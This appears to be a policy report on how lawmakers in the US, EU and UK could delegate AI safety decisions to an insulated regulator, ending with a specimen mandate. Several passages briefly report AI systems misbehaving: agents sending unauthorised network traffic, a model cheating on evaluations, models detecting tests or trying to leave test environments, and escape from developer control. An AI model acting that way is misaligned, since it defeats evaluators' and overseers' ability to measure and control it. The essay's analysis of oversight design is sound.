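Air quality is the best example. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Ozone may do some harm at any concentration, so science alone couldn't identify a safe level above zero. An appeals court complained that the EPA's reasoning would let it choose any limit from zero to just below the pollution levels in the smog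 that killed thousands of Londoners in 1952.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and wrote that the Court had never required Congress to state how much harm is too much. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, so it must say more about national air standards than about what counts as a country grain elevator.

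The EPA has used this freedom repeatedly. Its main annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, all under the same statutory wording. But the president can dismiss the agency's head, and in November 2025, under a new president, the EPA asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit. The agency therefore has goal independence in the weaker sense but is not insulated. Congress can also restrict which factors an agency may consider while leaving the level of a limit open. In *Whitman*, the Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits.

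The Court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charge telephone companies enough to fund "universal service", which subsidises connections for poor and rural customers. The challengers argued that a law raising money must include a rate or a cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan noted that their rule would allow an absurdly high numerical cap but not a tight limit in words. She considered it enough that "sufficient" funding set both a minimum and a maximum, and that Congress had described the services the money could support.

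A private company calculates how much money the fund needs, and its figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Kagan accepted this because the commission can change them. A supervisor can therefore have the final say without actively approving each decision, which would help an AI board whose supervisor usually agreed with it.

These cases suggest that Congress could lawfully tell an AI body to require safeguards "requisite to protect the public from catastrophe" without setting a target. Congress would be wise to define "catastrophe", because a body that could halt the training of any advanced model would have a great deal of power.

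### Who reads the mandate?

An agency that is allowed to have an open goal doesn't always have the last word on what that goal means. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. In *Cook*, the Court likewise refused to let the president alone decide what "for cause" means.

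After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", or by telling the agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples was a law that requires companies to report a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The wording of a statute could matter a lot for AI regulation. Suppose Congress copied California's single-incident definition of catastrophic risk, and a regulator treated ten linked attacks as one incident. A court would decide for itself whether the word "incident" covered them. If Congress had written "incident, as the regulator defines it", the court would mainly ask whether the regulator had stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

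Courts also require clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied this requirement, known as the major questions doctrine, to limit the EPA's climate rules in 2022. An AI regulator with a vague mandate could probably ask for better safeguards, but might lose in court if it banned a whole class of models.

### The European Union

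EU lawmakers have less trouble with insulation. The treaties forbid the European Central Bank from taking instructions from governments, and EU law often requires member states to protect the independence of their own regulators. In 2010, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German states could not supervise the authorities that enforced data protection rules against companies.

In the EU, the legal difficulty is with open goals, and it comes from a 1958 ruling. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal with levies on steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it was charged. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that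 the other body makes "actual economic policy". Delegating that much would transfer responsibility away from the institution to which the treaty had given it.

The Court relaxed this *Meroni* doctrine somewhat in 2014. EU lawmakers had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Britain objected that this left the agency too much discretion, but the Court upheld the power because lawmakers had limited it with conditions. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to orderly markets or financial stability that national regulators hadn't dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months.

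"Financial stability" is an open standard, so the Court doesn't insist on a numerical target, but it does expect lawmakers to limit when and how an agency acts. A separate EU agency could probably suspend an AI model that met listed conditions, but a law that simply told the agency to decide how much AI risk Europeans should accept would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The current AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission, which makes the decisions itself.

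EU lawmakers can also let an agency draft a decision and have the Commission adopt it. When Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, was failing in June 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board decided to sell it to a competitor for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. In 2024 the Court held that only this endorsement had made the plan legally binding. The Commission could not have examined the bank thoroughly in a few hours, so the agency had most of the practical influence over a decision for which the Commission was legally responsible.

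### The United Kingdom

British law has no equivalent of the *Slaughter* rule or the intelligible-principle test. Parliament can give a body any goal, however vague, and protect its members as strongly as it likes. The Chancellor, for instance, needs the agreement of a committee of MPs to dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts. Judges can stop a body from exceeding its statutory powers but can't strike down the statute for delegating too much.

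They can't protect it from repeal either. The UK's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of all MPs, or 434, to support an early election unless the government had lost a vote of confidence. On 28 October 2019 the government's motion for an early election got 299 votes. The next day the government introduced a short bill setting the election date, which needed only a simple majority, and it became law within the week. A statute that required a two-thirds vote to weaken an AI regulator's mandate could fail in the same way.

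Repeal still takes time, and ministers have to defend it in public. A government without a majority also needs other parties' votes. These obstacles are political, so an insulated body in Britain is safest when several parties want to keep it.

| Body | Can lawmakers insulate it? | Can it interpret an open goal? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency that regulates companies | No, the president can dismiss its heads | Yes | Courts decide what the law means unless Congress has delegated the question |
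| US Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes | The exception may not cover new powers far from monetary policy |
| US body that only assists Congress | Probably | Yes, but its views bind nobody | It can't enforce rules |
| US private board under a public supervisor | Partly | Only if the supervisor agrees | The president can dismiss the supervisor |
| EU agency | Yes | Within narrow conditions | The *Meroni* doctrine |
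| European Central Bank | Yes, by treaty | Yes | Member states can change the treaty |
| UK statutory body | Yes | Yes | A later Parliament can undo both |

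## Would delegating AI safety hold a governing coalition together?

Even where the law allows an insulated AI regulator, politicians need a reason to create one. Crowe found that delegation helps them manage diverse coalitions. His argument carries over to AI only if AI safety divides partners who agree on much else, each partner can accept what the regulator will probably do, ministers cannot reset its goal, and it is more predictable than the politics it replaces.

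### Delegating a dispute or postponing it

Politicians who can't agree often postpone a question, which can look like delegation. But if a government promises to return to the question in two years, the same people will have to agree then, and the existing rules stay in place until they do. A law that delegates the question lets a regulator decide without the politicians having to agree again.

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) explains why deadlocked lawmakers might permanently delegate a decision. Its argument starts with policy drift, which *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines as a change in a policy's effects that occurs because nobody updates it as circumstances change. For example, a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient.

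In their numerical example, one lawmaker wants an outcome of 0 and another wants 2, and both must approve any new law. Here 0 can stand for a strict outcome and 2 for a lenient one. The current rule produces 1.5. In the next period, circumstances will push the outcome to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each lawmaker's loss in each period is again the squared distance between the outcome and what she wants.

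If they do nothing, the strict lawmaker loses 2.25 now and expects to lose 2.5 later, for a total of 4.75. The lenient one expects to lose 0.75 in total. They can't agree on a new rule, because any change hurts one of them. But an agency that aimed for 1.45 and adjusted its policy to keep the outcome there in both periods would cut the strict lawmaker's loss to about 4.2 and the lenient one's to about 0.6. Any agency with a target between about 1.39 and 1.54 would leave both better off.

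The lawmakers can't get this result by promising to adjust the rule themselves. If the outcome moves to 2, the lenient lawmaker has exactly what she wants and will block the correction, and if it moves to 1, the strict one will block it for the same reason. An agency can adjust the rule without their votes, and they disagree too much to overturn its decision afterwards. Callander and Krehbiel answer the complaint that such lawmakers are just "kicking the can down the road" by pointing out that the lawmakers know the decision won't come back to them. The agency in this model knows nothing that the lawmakers don't, so delegation can benefit them even without any expertise.

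Lawmakers have more room to agree when circumstances change faster. If circumstances could move the outcome by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, the agency would have to aim for something between about 1.47 and 1.51. AI changes quickly, which should make delegation easier, but the drift in AI rules seems to run mostly towards leniency. Suppose both lawmakers know that the outcome will move to 2. The lenient one then accepts only an agency that aims for about 1.65 or more, and the strict one accepts only one that aims for about 1.77 or less. They can still agree, but only on an agency more lenient than today's rule, so delegation would prevent only part of the drift.

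The model also assumes that the agency's aims don't change. If a president can replace its head with someone who has different aims, policy can still drift after lawmakers delegate it, but for a different reason.

### Europe in late 2023

In autumn 2023 the European Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. At a technical meeting on 9 November, some governments objected to any rules for general-purpose models, then often called foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

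The two sides agreed on much else. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, by the governments of Italy, France and Germany (2023), welcomed the proposed law but argued that it should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. For foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, as Reuters reported in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). Developers would describe each model's abilities and limits in a document called a model card, and a new governance body could check that they did.

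In December, the negotiators reached a deal that put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but left the details to the Code of Practice and gave the Commission powers over enforcement and the compute threshold. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law as a whole a "realpolitik compromise".

The negotiators decided for themselves whether to regulate the models at all, the question that had divided them most, and Parliament largely won. They delegated only the decision about how developers should comply. The three governments still got a code and something close to the delay in penalties they had wanted, since the Commission couldn't fine these developers until a year after the duties began in August 2025.

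The Act delegated the details rather than postponing them. It set a date in May 2025 for the code and let the Commission write common rules itself if the code failed, so Parliament and the governments never had to agree on the details. The date fell after the European elections of June 2024 and the arrival of a new Commission, so the negotiators were letting people they hadn't chosen yet supervise the details. Lawmakers sometimes use deadlines for the opposite purpose, to get the details written while their own side is still in office. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of American rulemaking, predicts this when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

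Only some of the conditions for a coalition bargain were present. Neither side could rewrite the goal alone, because an amendment needs a proposal from the Commission and the approval of both Parliament and the Council. But the AI Office didn't exist yet, so neither side could know how strict it would be. A partner who expected to lose badly from a hostile regulator would not normally accept that much uncertainty. So either the negotiators cared more about the principle than the details, or both sides trusted the Commission.

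Other explanations fit at least as well. Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' sudden change of position to pressure from their national AI companies, which would also have preferred a code to detailed law. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told Reuters that the technological and legal terrain had "not yet been defined", which is a reason to wait for expertise. Delegation is also an EU habit. EU lawmakers left the details of the rules for high-risk systems to standards bodies too, even though the three governments wanted the law to focus on those uses. If lawmakers delegate details whether or not they disagree, disagreement probably isn't why they delegate.

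The German government is a better test because it was a coalition. Brantner was a Green, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, belonged to the pro-business Free Democrats. Wissing was pleased that the agreement would limit only the use of AI, while Brantner stressed both opportunities and risks, so each could present the code as a success. The coalition broke up a year later over the budget, a dispute that an AI regulator could not have prevented.

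The evidence needed to show that delegation held the bargain together is missing. It would have to include drafts or negotiators' accounts in which one side rejected detailed duties for foundation models, then accepted the law once those details had moved to the code. The positions the two sides published in November and the law that followed are consistent with a coalition bargain, but also with lobbying, habit or a lack of expertise.

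### The United States in 2026

American Republicans agree on much but are divided over AI, as the theory requires. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator. The bill failed, but in June Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

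Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA comes closest to Crowe's theory. Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg in July that it aimed to appease two of the administration's constituencies. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley companies were frustrated by inconsistent decisions. In June, for example, new export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily. Under the plan, both industries would have had more say in setting standards, and the president would no longer have had to choose between them case by case. The technology companies might have accepted a fairly strict regulator if its decisions were more consistent than the White House's.

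The plan also had opponents on the president's side. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Trump had not reviewed the plan, and his executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. A self-regulatory body would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members Trump can now dismiss, so neither industry could have been sure that the truce would last.

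Members of Congress have proposed giving the decision to quite different bodies. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill under which the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) cover the other two rivals to the FRONTIER Act in the table.

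| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would decide | Could the president control them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Private verifiers under a Commerce Department official | Indirectly, through the official |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The NSA | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security | Yes |
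| National AI Charter Act, a framework without a bill | Pramila Jayapal (Democrat) | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | Probably, for the new authority |

Gottheimer chose the NSA for its expertise, arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A Democrat who wanted a neutral referee would be unlikely to pick an intelligence agency that answers to a Republican president. His bill would limit the agency's review of a model to 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

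The FRONTIER Act is a better candidate for a coalition bargain, since its sponsors come from both parties and its wording leaves verifiers to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the sponsors disagree about whether it should override state laws. As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. A safety body can't easily settle a dispute over whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government.

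Lawmakers can trade concessions, however. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One side would get a stronger federal regulator and the other a single rulebook. This resembles coalition partners each taking the ministry they care about most, and it works without an independent body. Trahan's outline would give up most of the single rulebook, which may be why Obernolte is hesitating.

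In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill and everyone votes, they need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Callander and Krehbiel would expect lawmakers to delegate under these conditions, except that the president can dismiss the regulator's heads. Trump's appointees would interpret any vague mandate until January 2029, so Democrats would do better to write detailed rules. Trahan's revision does some of this by adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

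Members of Congress also have more to gain from keeping the issue. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their committees' powers. A new cross-party caucus plans to assess AI incidents itself. Politicians tend to keep control of issues that win them votes, such as taxes.

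The coalition explanation for the FRONTIER Act would be convincing if earlier drafts showed that Trahan and Obernolte had proposed different levels of acceptable risk and turned to verifiers because neither would give way. No such evidence is available. Obernolte's stated reasons in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) are protection from catastrophe and clear rules for developers. Bessent's plan does have a reported motive, but it comes from anonymous officials, and the administration had not adopted the plan when they described it.

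### Britain keeps the decision

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead brought AI policy into the Cabinet. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and appointed an AI minister to the Cabinet, although LBC reported that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded". In July the government had already set up a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) described as putting AI at the centre of government. Burnham's reason, given in a statement from 10 Downing Street, is that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

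The coalition theory would predict this, because Labour governs alone with a large majority. If the departments responsible for growth and security disagree about AI, the Prime Minister can settle it in his own committee. A junior coalition partner would like that arrangement much less.

Bernhard's version of the theory, in which backbenchers matter too, is harder to rule out. Labour MPs are pressing the government. Darren Jones wrote an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene, and Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. But according to a September article on Mondaq, a legal news site, Sobel's bill is likely to make little progress without government backing. Backbench pressure on this scale doesn't threaten Burnham's hold on office, so he has little reason to take the issue out of politics. But Labour was no weaker when it gave the Bank of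 England control of interest rates in 1997, so governing alone can't be the whole explanation.

Burnham's choice counts against two other explanations. A Prime Minister who wanted to avoid blame for an AI disaster wouldn't chair the committee responsible for preventing one, unless he expected more credit for acting than blame for failing. A government that lacks expertise can take the AI Security Institute's advice without giving it power, and Tucker makes this objection to insulating experts.

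Britain has postponed the larger question of whether to create a regulator. No law gives anyone the authority to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, and the same ministers will have to return to the question. Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, until late 2027 at the earliest. Cabinet records would contain evidence of whether ministers are avoiding a quarrel, waiting for better advice or just short of parliamentary time, but they normally stay closed for 20 years. The next general election, due by August 2029, may provide an earlier test. If it produced a coalition whose partners disagreed about AI, and they set up an insulated regulator that Labour had declined to create alone, the theory would have its first good British example.

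## How could a mandate for AI safety be written without a fixed target?

No measure of AI risk is good enough to serve as a target for an AI safety body the way 2% inflation does for a central bank. Lawmakers writing the body's mandate could put a number in the law anyway, or they could state an objective in words and let the body choose the number. They could decide how much harm is too much and let the body choose how to measure the danger. Or they could give it nothing to enforce and only require it to measure risk and publish the results. Recent bills and proposals include an example of each.

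### Four designs

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer that released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell whether the bill covers them. But the bill sets no result that a system has to achieve, so a developer could take part, do badly and release the system anyway.

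A number or definition in a statute can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But Broadband Breakfast notes that it applies only to incidents outside structured testing, and only to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

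*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes an objective stated in words for an independent British regulator. Developers would have to avoid imposing "intolerable risks" on society, protect their models from theft, and give information to regulators, users and the companies that build on their models. The regulator would work out what this requires, with the AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft also includes an objective stated in words, a "duty of care".

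*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with broad principles. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The argument depends on regulators knowing too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a safety plan is usually easier than writing the plan, but less so if only the company can run the tests.

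Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that sets a harm threshold, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model could foreseeably kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in the near future. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft specifies the harm but not how likely it must be, so the judge would have to decide whether, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough. Anthropic has an interest in making models hard to block.

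Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, suggests a purely advisory body of about fourteen scholars with $12 million a year. They would study whether companies' safety plans change what the companies do and how competition affects developers, and they wouldn't need access to any company's models. Wallsten thinks nobody yet knows what, if anything, governments should control in AI development.

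| Design | Accountability | Adaptability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the law | Clear about whom the law covers, but says little about safety | Low, because a change needs a new law | Companies lobby over the number when lawmakers write it, and have less to gain afterwards |
| Objective in words, number left to the body | Weak unless the body publishes its reasons | High | High, because the body relies on companies' information to interpret the words |
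| Harm level in the law, measures left to the body | Legislators answer for the harm level and the body for its measures | Fairly high | Moderate, because companies can still press for lenient measures |
| Duty to measure and publish | Outsiders can check the work, but nobody has to act on it | High | Low for decisions, but companies can withhold access or money |

The best starting point for a regulator with real powers is probably to fix the harm level in law and let the regulator choose the measures. A legislator can explain to voters why 50 deaths are too many, which is close to what Tucker asks of a mandate, but few could explain a time horizon. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding whom the law covers, and any regulator should also have to publish.

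### The objective and its rivals

The objective should specify what harm the body must prevent and how unlikely that harm should be. Lawmakers can state the harm in deaths or money, as long as they count linked events together. The probability is much harder to use, since a regulator would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

Lawmakers could instead approve a short list of example cases and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. They might decide, for instance, that no company may release a model that can talk a biology student through making a known virus, but that a company with a model that finds software flaws may sell it to security firms it has vetted. The body would compare new models with these examples, much as judges compare new cases with old ones. Coalition partners could also see roughly what they were agreeing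 to, which would be difficult with a phrase like "intolerable risks".

A ranking clause decides what happens when safety conflicts with growth. The Bank of England's "subject to that" is a good example to follow. Suppose a developer could fix a dangerous flaw with a safeguard that takes 10 days to install or one that takes 60. If both make the model safe enough, the body should accept the quicker one. If only the slower one does, the body should require it despite the 50 extra days. Ministers can still shift the emphasis by letter, as the Financial Policy Committee's remit letters show, so the mandate should say that such a letter does not justify accepting more risk.

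Security agencies may want a model because it is dangerous. The mandate could let the government use such a model under a written exemption that names the responsible minister, without letting the developer sell it to the public.

### Measures the body has to defend

The body should publish each measure before using it and explain what it stands for, how it might mislead and what reading would make the body act. Medical researchers register trials in advance so that they can't change the criteria for success after seeing the results, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). If some evidence would help attackers, the body can withhold it for a stated reason and period, but it should still disclose that it made a decision.

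A measure can be useful without estimating risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If a check takes 90 days and the developer builds its next model in 60, the new model will be ready 30 days before the check on the last one is finished. This gap is a warning sign rather than a measure of safety, because a long check can still be a bad one. But delay can matter. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

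A measure can break when models reach the top of its scale, learn the answers or detect that they are being tested. The mandate should treat a measure as broken when competent people score it in different ways and get readings on both sides of the level that triggers action, because it then can't settle the decision. If every reading falls on the same side, the body can keep using the measure, however far apart the readings are.

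The mandate should also specify what happens when a measure breaks and the body has not yet replaced it. The stricter outcome should normally apply, because a developer would gain by breaking a measure if that led to no action. After replacing a measure, the body should report the old and new ones side by side for a year. If 12 of 40 models fail the old test and only 4 fail the new one, outsiders can ask why eight fewer failed.

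### Revision and override

Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as people learn which practices work, and a timetable can encourage this shift. Each year the body could review its measures and identify which of its judgements have become consistent enough to write down as rules. "Protect your models from theft" might become a list of security controls by the third year. Nguyen and colleagues would write the duty to revise measures into the body's charter and have the body state that its early results deserve only provisional confidence.

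A coverage threshold can adjust automatically to some extent. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the rules could apply to any model within one order of magnitude of the highest-compute model at the time. If training that model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the rules would start at 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then trained one with 5 × 10²⁷, they would start at 5 × 10²⁶. The threshold would change without a vote, but the rules would stop covering some older models that were no safer than before, and would miss small models that better training had made powerful.

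At the other extreme, the Risk Evaluation Act lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary law, a joint resolution must pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president, or win two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The bill also sets no deadline for Congress to vote on the proposal, so the secretary can do little more than suggest legislation.

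The joint-resolution rule has one advantage, which is that a secretary who answers to the president couldn't exempt nearly every company by raising the threshold to 10²⁸. But the rule would also prevent a careful secretary from lowering the threshold, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that some high-risk systems might sit below it. If training became twice as efficient every year, then by the end of the seven-year testing programme developers could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with less than 1% of that compute.

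Much depends on what happens if legislators do nothing:

| Override rule | Result if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|
| Congress must approve a change by joint resolution (Risk Evaluation Act) | The old number stays |
| Congress may cancel a change by joint resolution (most US federal rules since 1996) | The new number applies |
| The European Parliament or the Council may object within a few months (EU compute threshold) | The new number applies |
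| Legislators must approve only changes that loosen the rules | Stricter numbers apply and looser ones don't |

Congress can't let a single house veto an agency's decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this is unconstitutional. Requiring Congress to vote only when the body loosens its rules suits a danger that might be irreversible, but an overcautious body could then tighten them for years without a vote. Lawmakers could limit this by letting the body lower a compute threshold by at most a factor of ten between votes.

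Congress may never test the joint-resolution rule. The bill was still waiting in the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), the AI industry's opposition might still stop it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

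### Members, money and an end date

Rosenbacke and colleagues have drafted terms for a small independent body that would judge AI developers' public statements about who can stop a dangerous project. It would have five to seven members, and no company under judgement could have a seat. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money, and the body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they might benefit if the idea spread.

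Letting board members police each other keeps politicians out, but it may not prevent what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. A committee of legislators with the power to approve appointments and dismissals could be a better check. In the United States, the president could still dismiss the heads of any such regulator.

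Wallsten would protect his proposed body's budget with an endowment that donors can't take back, partly because the US AI Safety Institute lost its original purpose in less than two years. The endowment would need to be about $300 million if it paid out 4% a year. At the same rate, a regulator with 100 engineers earning $1 million each would need $2.5 billion for their salaries alone, so an endowment suits an advisory body better. A regulator could instead collect a levy under a budget that the legislature fixes for several years. Nguyen and colleagues would have companies commit money and access to their models in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

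Outside reviewers should look at decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed in 2023. Reviewers who examined only FINMA's orders might have found nothing wrong with them.

A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Risk Evaluation Act has one that takes effect after seven years. Such a clause prevents a useless programme from lasting forever, but it also gives companies a date to wait for and lets anyone who can block a renewal end the programme. Short time limits suit individual measures better than the body that issues them. A measure could lapse after two years unless the body justified it again, while the body itself ran for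 ten years.

### A specimen mandate

The specimen below is only an illustration. It assumes British law, under which Parliament can insulate a regulator. A new Authority makes the decisions, and the existing AI Security Institute does the testing.

1. Objective. The Authority must keep the risk of severe harm from advanced AI models acceptably low. Severe harm means that one event, or several linked events, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than £1 billion of damage.
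2. Examples. Parliament approves a list of example cases and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. The Authority must decide similar cases alike and report any case that the list doesn't cover to Parliament within 30 days.
3. Other aims. Subject to clause 1, the Authority must impose no more cost or delay than it needs to.
4. Measures. The Authority publishes each measure, its known faults and the reading that triggers action before using it. The Institute takes the readings. When the Authority allows a release, it publishes its reasons and a prediction that events could prove wrong within a year.
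5. Broken measures. If competent ways of scoring a measure lead to different decisions, the Authority publishes all the readings and stops relying on the measure. Until it has a replacement, the stricter outcome applies unless other published evidence justifies a milder one.
6. Revision. The Authority reviews its measures every year. Parliament votes on the examples every three years.
7. Ministers. A minister may direct the Authority only in writing and with published reasons. A direction to block a release takes effect at once and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A direction to allow a release takes effect only after both Houses approve it.
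8. Members and money. Five members serve single seven-year terms that end in different years. A minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss a member. Parliament fixes the budget for five years at a time.
9. Outside review. Reviewers whom the same committee appoints examine a sample of decisions each year, including decisions not to act, and publish what they find.
10. End date. The Authority closes after ten years unless Parliament renews it.

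Clause 7 treats the two kinds of direction differently because a developer may not be able to undo a release. If a minister could allow a release for 28 days, the developer could publish the model's weights on the first day, and a later vote in Parliament could not undo it.

### When a measure gives three readings

Suppose the Authority has announced that any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours needs extra safeguards before release. A developer submits a model that cheats in the tests, and the Institute gets the three readings METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scores the cheating. If the 40-hour limit were in a statute that didn't mention cheating, the developer would argue for 11 hours and a court might have to decide.

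Under clause 5, the Authority publishes all three readings and stops using the measure, because the readings lead to different decisions. It could have kept the measure if the limit had been four hours, since every reading is higher than that. The extra safeguards apply unless other evidence shows that the model doesn't need them. The Authority might look at how long the Institute's experts took to get round the existing safeguards and whether the model tried to leave its test environment, and compare the results with Parliament's examples.

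The public can't check whether the model was dangerous, but they can check that the Authority published every reading, dropped the measure, applied the stricter outcome or gave its evidence for a milder one, and treated the model like the nearest example on the list. If the model wasn't dangerous, its users waited for safeguards they didn't need, but the developer had no reason to hope for a confusing result.

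### When a minister wants a yes

Suppose a developer promises to build a £5 billion data centre in Britain if it can release a model by the end of the month. The Authority refuses because the model gave biology students step-by-step guidance on a task that Parliament has listed as unacceptable. The business secretary wants the data centre and asks the Authority to reconsider.

She can't rely on clause 3, because cost and delay count only once the risk is acceptable. Under clause 8 she can't dismiss a member without the MPs' committee or cut the budget before the five years are up. She can issue a written direction under clause 7, but the model stays off the market until both Houses have voted. The public can see why the Authority refused, what reasons she gave and how each MP voted, so voters will know who allowed the release if the model later helps someone cause a disaster.

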